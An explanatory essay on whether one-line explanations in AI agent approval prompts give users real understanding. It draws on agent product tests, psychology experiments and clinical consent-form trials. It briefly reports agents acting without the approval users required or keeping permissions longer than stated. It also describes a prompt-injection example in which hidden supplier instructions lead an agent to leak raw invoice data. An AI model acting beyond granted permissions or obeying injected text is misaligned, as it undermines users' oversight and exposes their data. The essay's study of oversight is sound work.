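# Whether one-line explanations of AI agent actions produce real understanding

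## What an approval prompt shows and what understanding it would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents pause before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, a request that the user must accept or refuse before the agent continues. The prompt often includes a one-line explanation, a sentence in ordinary language saying what the action does or is for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) treats this pause as the main place where a person's judgment still enters the agent's work. How much judgment enters depends on what the user understands when they click "Yes".

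A user who approves a harmful action may not have read the one-line explanation, may have read it without understanding it, or may have understood it correctly when the line itself was misleading. All three failures leave the same record of a prompt, a "Yes" and an executed command, but they need different fixes. For example, showing fewer prompts may help a user who has stopped reading, but it doesn't help one who carefully reads a misleading line.

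### From a request to a single command

An agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. The software around the model carries out actions on the computer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a request to run something. OpenAI's example is `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text it sent before, and sends it all back to the model, which can then return another tool call. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead.

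An action at this level is one tool call, which for a coding agent is often a single-line command. Some commands, such as `ls`, change nothing, while others install software, overwrite files or publish code, and their effects remain after the agent has finished. The consequence of an action is what changes if it runs, including how much, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

When an agent makes a tool call that needs approval, the software displays something about the command and waits for the user's decision before running it. According to OpenAI, Codex in its "Auto" setting works freely inside the project folder but stops for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Anthropic lists a fixed set of read-only commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, normally runs without a prompt. In Claude Code's manual mode, other commands need approval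 unless the user has saved a rule that allows them. Both companies also offer an automatic reviewer that takes the user's place.

### What products displayed in 2026

Runtime approval, meaning approval while the agent is working, is common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. They relied on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so the count reflects what companies have published about their products, not necessarily what users encountered.

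Approval prompts varied widely in how much they showed. By default, ChatGPT's Actions feature and the agent Manus showed little more than "Allow this action?" Google's Gemini CLI added an explanation of the risk when the agent needed wider permissions. Devin, a coding agent, presented a plan for the whole task, and later the changed code for review. Most prompts, however, showed a raw command on a single line, which Wang and colleagues describe as the case where information is shallowest. But a raw command is more useful than a bare "Allow this action?" because a programmer can at least look it up.

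Claude Code has been classed among the products that show raw command text, but the prompt in Anthropic's documentation also includes a short description. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), the user sees the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this kind; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. Three of the four let the command run, and two of those three also reduce the number of later prompts. The prompt does not show whether the user could reverse the action.

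The model that proposes a command also writes its one-line description. In Claude Code 1.0.122, an older release, Anthropic gave each command an optional description field and instructed the model to fill it "in 5-10 words, in active voice". The instruction includes examples: "List files in current directory" for `ls` and "Install package dependencies" for `npm install`. The examples all describe what the command does, but not how far its effect reaches or whether it is permanent, though there was little to say about either for such mild commands.

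Documentation describes how a product's maker intends it to work. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents themselves in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and had them draft and send email under each permission setting. They then withdrew the permission to check whether the chatbots really lost it.

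Four of the five asked for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT in chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to switch this off or approve in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote machine, they found no permission to set and no opportunity to approve or refuse, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Claude created an email draft without showing a prompt even though its setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's log contained a tag marking the request as one that required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

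These observations are hard to reconcile with a broader claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. The claim may hold for products as a whole, since nearly all of them let the user set some rule or boundary. It fails for the email draft, where the software did not apply the rule the user had set. Hands-on testing is the better evidence here, although it covers only a few weeks and the products change constantly.

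A Claude Cowork prompt gave users wrong information. When the agent needed to delete files in a folder, the prompt warned how long the permission would last, implying that it ended when the user started a new task. Michael and Roesner found that the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task, so even a user who read the warning carefully and understood it would wrongly believe the permission had ended.

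### One line and one command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a project that no longer compiles. After a few steps, the agent shows an approval prompt with the line "Clean up leftover build files" above the command `git clean -fdx`.

Git is a program that records the history of a project's files. It keeps copies only of tracked files, the ones developers have told it to record. Everything else in the folder is untracked. Most projects also have a list of files for Git to ignore. Developers put compiled output on this list because a computer can produce it again in minutes. They also list local settings, which often include passwords, to keep them out of the history they share with others.

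`git clean` deletes untracked files. The `f` stands for "force", and by default the command deletes nothing without it (Git, 2026, manual for version 2.55.0). The `d` extends the deletion to untracked folders, and the `x` extends it to ignored files. One reason the manual gives for using `x` is to remove all build products, so the agent's line is a fair description of why people run this command. But the command deletes every untracked file below the folder where it runs, except those in separate Git repositories. That includes the compiled output, the file of passwords, and the page of code that the developer wrote this morning and had not yet recorded in Git. Git has no copy of any of them. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of Git's standard handbook, warns that "there is often no retrieving the content of those files".

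A user who sees only the line is missing at least this much:

- The extent of the deletion. It could be three files or thirty thousand, and "leftover build files" covers only some of them.
- Whether anyone can reverse it. "Clean up" is what people do to a desk, where the papers end up in a drawer.
- Who bears the loss. On a shared machine the folder may hold the only copy of a colleague's data.
- How likely harm is. In a copy of the project that the developer downloaded ten minutes ago, the command is almost certainly harmless. In a folder that has been in use for a year it probably destroys something.

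The raw command fills only part of this gap. An expert who sees the `x` knows that the command will delete ignored files and that Git cannot restore them, but not which files those are. That depends on the folder, which neither the explanation nor the command describes. The same prompt can therefore appear before a routine cleanup or before the loss of a week's work.

The missing facts are easy to obtain. Running `git clean -ndx` instead of `git clean -fdx` lists what would be deleted without deleting anything, and Git's handbook recommends this to anyone unsure of the effect. It also suggests a safer command, `git stash --all`, which clears the folder but saves what was there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manual for people who build agents, recommends that a prompt pair its plain-language summary with a separate colour signal for reversibility: green for easily undone,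 yellow for hard to undo, and red for irreversible. Under this scheme, `git clean -fdx` would be marked red.

Brevity is only part of the problem. "Delete all untracked files, including ignored settings; no undo" is nine words long, within Anthropic's limit for its descriptions. It conveys far more than the original line, at least to a reader who knows what "untracked" means.

### Three levels of understanding

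Saying that a user "understood" the prompt can mean several things. The weakest is that the user can repeat the line. For example, a user who is asked what the agent was trying to do might answer that it was trying to clean up some build files. This answer shows only that the user read the sentence.

A user who can predict what will change understands a good deal more. This user knows that the command will delete the compiled output and the passwords but leave the recorded source code, and that Git cannot restore the deleted files. The most demanding level is telling a harmful request from a harmless one, which here means approving `git clean -fdx` in the fresh copy and refusing it in the folder that holds a year of unrecorded work.

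These levels resemble a 1995 scheme by Mica Endsley, an engineer known for research on how pilots keep track of a changing situation. She distinguished between perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Repeating the line requires only perception. Predicting the change requires both comprehension and projection, because the user has to understand that `x` applies to ignored files before foreseeing that the passwords will be deleted. Telling harmful from harmless also requires comparing the predicted change with what the user wants. Endsley treated the decision as a separate stage, which makes sense here because a user may foresee exactly which files will be deleted and still not know that a colleague needs them.

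Hossain and colleagues draw on Endsley's concepts of comprehension and projection to design their own prompt, and they illustrate the problem with an invoice task. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, and a one-line explanation such as "Send report.csv to the auditor" would be true. A user could predict the immediate effect, that the auditor will receive the file, and still approve what they had forbidden. To refuse, they would need to know where the file's contents came from.

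Testing this last level requires two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted actions that they approve. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 100% on both, one who refuses everything scores 0% on both, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both. None of them has learned anything from the prompts. Only a gap between the two rates shows that reviewers can tell the two kinds of action apart. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface can lower the unsafe rate simply by making people refuse more. Whatever legal effect the click has, meaningful oversight here means review by a person who can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and can stop them, and that requires a gap between the rates.

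All of this concerns tested comprehension, which researchers measure with questions that have right and wrong answers, such as whether the file with the passwords will still exist afterwards, or whether Git can restore this morning's page of code. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand, for instance on a scale from one to seven. A user could choose seven for "Clean up leftover build files", which has no difficult words, and get both questions wrong, or choose two and get both right. Hossain and colleagues therefore record accuracy on comprehension questions separately from people's reported confidence. The distinction matters in practice because nobody takes a test before clicking "Yes" in ordinary use, so users have only their felt understanding to go by.

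### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Researchers have tested patients on consent forms for decades. A patient who signs one before an operation authorises a surgeon whose technique the patient cannot check, and has to decide from a description. A user who cannot read shell commands is in a similar position when approving an agent's action. The comparison is weaker for professional developers, some of whom know the commands well enough to check the description against them.

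The larger difference is pace. A patient usually makes one considered decision about an operation, with time to read and a clinician to question. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins, can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, hardly arises for a person who signs one form. The medical evidence is therefore more informative when it shows misunderstanding. If patients misunderstand a plain sentence with time to spare and a clinician in the room, developers in the middle of a task are unlikely to do better with one of similar difficulty. Evidence that patients understand such a sentence is less informative, because developers may still click past it.

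## Why a short explanation can inform or only reassure

Psychological research supports two opposite expectations about a one-line explanation like "Clean up leftover build files". One is that people base decisions on the overall meaning of what they read, so a single well-chosen sentence can help them more than a page of detail. The other is that a short, easy sentence mainly makes people feel that they understand. Both views come from experiments, mostly done before AI agents existed, and some have held up much better than others.

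### Gist and exact wording

The main argument for brevity comes from fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. It holds that people store a message in two forms at once: verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words and numbers but fades quickly, and gist memory, which keeps the meaning less precisely but lasts longer. Adults rely mostly on gist. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of Farmer Brown, who owns 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. The three numbers are the verbatim memory, and the gist is that he has more cows than dogs.

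Gist also varies in precision. The coarsest level is categorical (some risk or none), and the next is ordinal (more risk or less). *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to flu vaccines, therefore asked people to rate the risk as none, low, medium or high. Other theories would consider this question too vague to be useful.

For the command `git clean -fdx`, the verbatim content is the command itself and perhaps the number of files it will delete. To decide whether to approve it, a user needs the gist, which is first categorical (will it permanently delete anything I want?) and then ordinal (does it do more than I asked for?). A user who gets both right can decide well without remembering what the `x` stands for. "Clean up leftover build files" conveys a gist of routine tidying, which is wrong if the folder is full of work never added to Git. Fuzzy-trace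 theory therefore supports a short explanation only if it conveys the right gist. A wrong gist may even do more harm than no explanation, because the user remembers it after forgetting the exact command.

Users who can't read shell commands need the gist stated for them, because working it out from the raw command takes skill. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* similarly links weak basic literacy to poor comprehension of health information. The leaflet's designers therefore supplied the gist, for example by writing "most people" beside "98 out of 100".

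In two earlier randomised trials, materials like the leaflet improved comprehension. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites a study of charts that show risks as rows of icons. The charts increased patients' willingness to take a new medicine most when they also explained the gist of the risks and benefits. This result is harder to interpret, because patients can become more willing without understanding more. The equivalent for an agent would be a one-line explanation that leads users to approve more actions, which is good or bad depending on what they approve.

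One experiment is evidence against the worry that vague labels make people stop looking for information. In *The Influence of Verbatim Versus Gist Formatting* (Nolte, Loeckenhoff and Reyna, 2020), 68 younger and 66 older adults chose health insurance, once with exact numbers and once with labels such as "good" or "extremely poor". The older adults looked up more information when they saw the labels.

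### Knowing what something is for

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, an error they named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding lower than they had at first. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

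People reliably lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this illusion of explanatory depth again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. The meaning of the drop is less certain. Researchers usually interpret it as people discovering specific gaps in their knowledge, such as how a zipper works, when they try to explain it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices that people hadn't explained.

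A second experiment, with 327 people, added a group who copied out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, by about half as much. A third experiment, with 264 people, found the same pattern across zippers, snow and trade with China. Some of the drop may therefore come from being asked the same question twice. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* mentions another possible cause, regression to the mean, in which extreme first answers tend to be followed by more average ones. So a drop in felt understanding is evidence of overconfidence, but a poor measure of how much a particular person had misunderstood.

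One proposed cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* attributes this confusion partly to ordinary language, since "How does this work?" can mean either. A one-line explanation such as "Clean up leftover build files" states what a command is for, and a user who knows that may feel they also know how the command works.

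The parallel is loose, however. A user needs to know what will be missing afterwards, not how Git searches a folder, and these experiments didn't ask people to rate how well they could foresee consequences. Users may also think of a command as a procedure, like cooking pasta, and people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly accurately.

### An empty reason at the copier

More troublingly, people may respond to the presence of an explanation and ignore its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this at a library copier at the City University of New York. An experimenter approached 120 people just before they put in their money and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information,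 since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.

The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person they interrupted, and as big if they had more. The shares who agreed were:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

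For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they say yes to a favour if it comes with any reason. When the favour was big, people paid attention to the reason itself, and the empty one worked no better than giving no reason.

These samples are very small. The famous effect is the difference between 14 people out of 15 and 9 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 14 points. There is even weaker evidence that empty reasons work for small favours but not for big ones, because that claim depends on the difference between two differences, which is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19. The popular claim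 that the word "because" persuades people regardless of what follows doesn't match even the original table.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried to repeat the result in three studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Neither of the other two reproduced the 1978 pattern. These were partial replications, because Folkes had changed some of the wordings. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

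Langer and colleagues also tested written requests, which are closer to an approval prompt. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people picked from the telephone directory. Physicians returned 11 of 20 when the cover letter had a form they were used to, and 6 of 19 when it didn't. The other group showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggested that those people were used to different kinds of letter, but this is weak support because they came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

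The copier experiment is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. One hypothesis relevant to agents is that people attend to reasons only when a request looks burdensome. People at the copier could judge from the number of pages how long they would have to wait. At an approval prompt, saying yes takes one click whether the command lists files or deletes a year of work. If the hypothesis holds, people may approve a destructive command with a mild description without considering the reason given for it.

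### Easy texts and the wish to ask an expert

Research on science writing offers better evidence that simple wording can reassure people too much. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) ran two experiments in which laypeople read arguments for scientific claims. Some read versions full of technical terms, and others read versions with familiar words instead. The easy versions persuaded readers more, and made them more confident in their own judgment of the claim and less inclined to turn to an expert.

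*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later study that used real articles. In it, 73 German adults each read four articles about health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two articles were from the popular press and two were written for experts. After the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their understanding and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Popular articles also leave out details, so this study isolates the effect of easy words less well than the 2012 experiments did.

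*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reports that the effect of easy wording has held across different topics and that it appears even when the source is obviously not credible. Warning readers that a topic is complex or disputed weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the study itself, 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change each read four short texts. Easy wording swayed them only when the text agreed with what they already believed.

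That limit gives agent users little reassurance. An agent usually proposes a step towards what the user just asked for, so its explanation will tend to fit the user's expectations.

Readers may well understand an easy text better than a difficult one, but that doesn't mean they can judge whether it is true. For an agent's user, looking up the command, running the version that only lists the files, or asking a colleague is like consulting an expert. If the results carry over, a plainer line will make users less likely to do any of these. That is harmless when the line is accurate, but it removes a safeguard when the line is misleading.

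### What people learn from an empty explanation

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared empty and useful explanations from an AI adviser, and measured both what people learned and how they felt about it. The 189 participants chose the age at which a person should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third saw only that answer, a third also got an empty explanation, and the rest also got an explanation they could use on other cases. All then did ten new cases without help.

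For a person who should wait until 70 to file, the empty explanation was that doing so "produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful one was that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Both are short and easy to read, but only the second connects the answer to a fact about the person, their long lifespan.

On the test, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. Empty explanations taught people nothing measurable, and people did clearly better with useful ones. People who had seen useful explanations also earned significantly more bonus money for accuracy than people who had seen none, but their error was not significantly smaller.

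Yet the two groups who received explanations were equally satisfied with the adviser, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the study's best-known result, but it reveals less about felt understanding than it may seem to, because two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about enjoying the adviser. A separate score measured whether people thought the explanations had helped them understand, which is closer to what consent researchers ask patients. The useful explanations scored somewhat higher on this measure, though the difference could be due to chance. People who gave higher scores also tended to make smaller errors, so felt understanding had some value as a guide in this study, though it was a weak one.

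Participants given empty explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none. The experiment's setting differs from an approval prompt because the adviser was always right and people saw its explanation after they had answered. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation helps anyone catch a mistake.

### The cost of finding a mistake

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is about catching AI mistakes. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it, and some researchers concluded that people avoid effort unless a design forces them to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation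 reduces overreliance only if it makes mistakes easier to find.

In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one, correctly in about 80% of cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted wrong suggestions less often. Mazes of that size were hard to solve alone, but following the highlighted path was still fairly easy.

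The form of the explanation mattered as well as its content. Another group got the same path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". These did no better than no explanation, because following them through the maze took too much effort. A version that was much easier to check turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance then fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version, and each saw only a few wrong suggestions. In a further experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

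As a rough example, suppose that one approval prompt in 100 would destroy three hours of work, and that checking always reveals which one. Checking then saves an average of 1.8 minutes per prompt, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. Reading a short list of the files to be deleted might take 20 seconds, which is worthwhile, but looking up three options in a manual might take five minutes, which isn't. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the saving drops to 11 seconds, and even the short list isn't worth reading. A user who approves without checking may therefore be making a sensible choice, at least if the lost work would be their own and not a colleague's.

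A one-line explanation makes a prompt quicker to read, but it doesn't necessarily make a mistake easier to find. In the maze experiments, the researchers drew the path for every wrong answer through a wall, so the error was visible. An explanation like "Clean up leftover build files" contains no such sign, and the user still has to inspect the folder to discover that it is incomplete. The maze results therefore support explanations that show the facts a user would need to check, but offer little support for fluent descriptions.

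### Predictions for a single command

Suppose that researchers show users `git clean -fdx` in a fresh copy of a project and in an old folder that holds unrecorded work. Some users see only the command. Others also see a purpose line, "Clean up leftover build files". A third group sees an accurate consequence line: "Permanently deletes 3 files you wrote today" in the old folder, and "Deletes only files the build can recreate" in the fresh one. The five accounts lead to different expectations:

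| Account | Purpose line | Consequence line |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-trace theory | Users take away "tidying" and approve in both folders | Users approve in the fresh copy and refuse in the old folder |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Felt understanding is high, then falls when users try to explain what will change | Felt understanding falls less, because the line already states the change |
| Empty reasons | Approvals rise in both folders, as long as the request looks minor | Approvals rise in both folders unless the line makes the request look costly |
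| Simplified texts | Users grow more confident and look up the command less often | The same, which does no harm while the line is true |
| Cost of checking | Unsafe approvals stay about as common as with the command alone | Unsafe approvals fall, especially when users have much to lose |

Showing users a false description of an action's consequences would further distinguish the accounts. If the prompt in the old folder wrongly read "Deletes only files the build can recreate", fuzzy-trace theory and the work on simplified texts both suggest that most users would believe it. The account in which users weigh the effort of checking against the stakes predicts that some would catch the error if the prompt also included a short list of the files, and that more would catch it as the stakes rose.

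## What patients understand from long and short consent forms

Most research on how well people understand consent forms concerns clinical trials, in which doctors test a treatment on volunteers. Before joining, each volunteer signs a consent form that describes the study, its risks and the volunteer's rights.

### What people know after they have signed

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies that had tested trial participants, or parents who decided for a child. Two of the points tested need explaining. A placebo is a dummy treatment, and randomisation means that chance decides who gets which treatment. The pooled shares of people who understood each point were:

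| Point | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
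| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

People best understood ideas they already knew from ordinary life, such as being free to leave something they had joined. Randomisation is harder to understand, perhaps because patients expect a doctor to choose the treatment that suits them best.

More people understood the risks (67.0%) than could name one (54.9%). The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap is only approximate, but it fits another finding from Tam and colleagues, that people scored lower on several points when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The same may be true of approval prompts. A user who correctly answers yes to "Will this delete files?" might struggle to say which ones.

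Understanding of these points had not measurably improved in 30 years. Tam and colleagues offer four possible reasons: understanding may have reached its ceiling, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may have made too little effort, or the data may have been too sparse to show an improvement. Their analysis can't distinguish between these.

Understanding also varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. The share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group considering an HIV vaccine trial in the United States. The paper concludes that only a small minority understood placebos, randomisation and risks, but its own table shows that in most of the studies that asked about randomisation,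 about half of the participants or more answered correctly.

Surveys like these show that many people agree to things they can't later describe, but they don't show why. A low score could mean that people never read the form, read it without understanding it, or understood it and then forgot. Some researchers tested people within an hour of consent, and others tested them years later. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to name a risk. Most of the surveys covered only people who had agreed to take part, so they largely missed people who understood the risks and refused.

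A survey also cannot show whether people learned something from the form, heard it from a nurse, or already knew it. Telling these apart requires giving different forms to comparable groups of people.

### A shorter form in a real trial

The largest such comparison took place within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should start taking medicines. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, randomly assigned 154 trial sites in 21 countries to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821 words that had simpler sentences, tables and bulleted lists. Each site used the same form for everyone so that staff wouldn't confuse the two. After signing, 4,229 people answered questions about the study.

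The section on risks shrank from 616 words in the standard version to 211 in the concise version, and some of the cuts removed substance. Both versions mentioned that HIV can become resistant to medicines, but only the standard version explained that this might leave readers with fewer medicines to use when their risk of disease was high. The concise version also omitted the warning that someone at home or at work might notice the medicines and discover that the person had HIV.

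The main test question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early and who waited. The right answer was "a random method like flipping a coin". The wrong answers included what each participant wanted and what the researchers thought best for them. The share who answered correctly was 82.0% with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise form.

Grady and colleagues used a non-inferiority trial to test whether the concise form was at worst slightly worse on this question, not whether it was better. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, in this case 7.5 percentage points. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data. The concise form passes only if that range includes no loss of 7.5 points or more. A range from 9 points worse to 3 points better would have failed because it includes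 losses of up to 9 points.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between sites, the concise form came out 0.75 points ahead, with a range from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better. It therefore passed, but there was no sign that it had helped. Both groups had a median score of 13 out of 16 on the full test.

Other differences between people and sites were larger. Of those who hadn't finished high school, 73% understood randomisation, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% understood randomisation, compared with 78% elsewhere. Mailing the form early may help, but the researchers didn't assign sites to do this, and the sites that did may have been better run in other ways.

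Conversations with staff may have hidden a real difference between the forms. At nearly half the sites, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the study. If a nurse describes the coin flip, a patient can answer the question correctly regardless of which form they read. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that randomising so many sites was meant to isolate the effect of the form. Randomisation makes the conversations similar in the two groups on average, but it can't reveal a difference in understanding that the conversations removed. The problem is worse in a non-inferiority trial, because anything that makes the groups more alike makes the new form more likely to pass.

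START is therefore good evidence that a clinic with staff on hand can use a much shorter form. It is weaker evidence about someone who has only the text, as most people do at an approval prompt.

### Three lengths of the same form

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested the text alone. The researchers asked 334 US adults to imagine being patients invited to join a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Each read one of three forms online, then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at it.

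The long form was the one the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in the actual trial. For the medium form, the researchers removed repetition, simplified the wording, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. They based the short form on a template from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and also used plain wording, tables and timelines.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
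|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average test score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

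The medium form clearly did best, but for different reasons in each comparison. It differed from the long form in length, wording and layout, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. Emanuel and colleagues credit the plain language, tables and timelines more than the length. Evidence from the short form supports this view, since it shared those features and its readers were also much more likely than readers of the long form to know the most common risk.

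The medium and short forms had similar wording and layout, so the difference in their readers' results probably comes from what the short form left out. The short form's readers did significantly worse on three of the 14 questions. They did nearly as well on the most common risk and randomisation, where the differences could be due to chance. Their worse answers were probably on more practical matters, since 14.5% of them wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 9.3% of the medium form's readers and 2.9% of the long form's.

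Emanuel and colleagues also say that the short form produced the same comprehension as the long one, but they found only that the difference was not significant. Unlike Grady and colleagues, they set no limit in advance on how much worse the short form could be, and with just over 100 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The participants were not patients and had no real decision to make. They knew the researchers would test their comprehension, and timers on each page encouraged them to read it. Patients whose health depends on the choice might read more carefully, or might be too ill or worried to. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the trial, so outsiders can't confirm that they had predicted the medium form would do best. The difference in overall scores is probably too large to be due to chance. The results for single questions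 are less reliable, because the researchers compared many of them without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers reported that the medium form neither improved nor reduced comprehension among less educated and minority participants. This is disappointing because less educated readers are among those plain language is supposed to help most.

A short form may lose less if its intended readers help choose what stays in. Carnegie Mellon University describes a trial in which Krishnamurti and Argo built consent forms around what potential participants considered relevant. The shortened form was 86% shorter than the original and produced equal understanding among 118 people with severe asthma, although a trial of that size could have missed a modest drop in understanding.

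### Forms that people don't read

A shorter form might also help by getting more people to read it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) tested this in Japan with people invited to join a long-term genetic study. The standard form had 10,459 Japanese characters and the short one had 3,602. The researchers kept the typeface, number of illustrations and difficulty of vocabulary the same, so this trial isolated the effect of length better than the others did. They mailed the forms to 581 people before a health check, where a researcher also spent five to eight minutes explaining the study.

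Among those who then agreed to take part, 53% of the short-form group and 47% of the standard group had read at least half of the form. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. About a third of those who agreed in each group had read none of the form.

Among people who had read at least half of their form, the short form made no consistent difference to what they remembered. Short-form readers were more likely to know that their names would not become public (99% against 90%), but less likely to remember the policy on sharing individual results (84% against 96%). Only 45% of standard-form readers and 35% of short-form readers knew of the risk that their personal information might become public despite the researchers' intentions.

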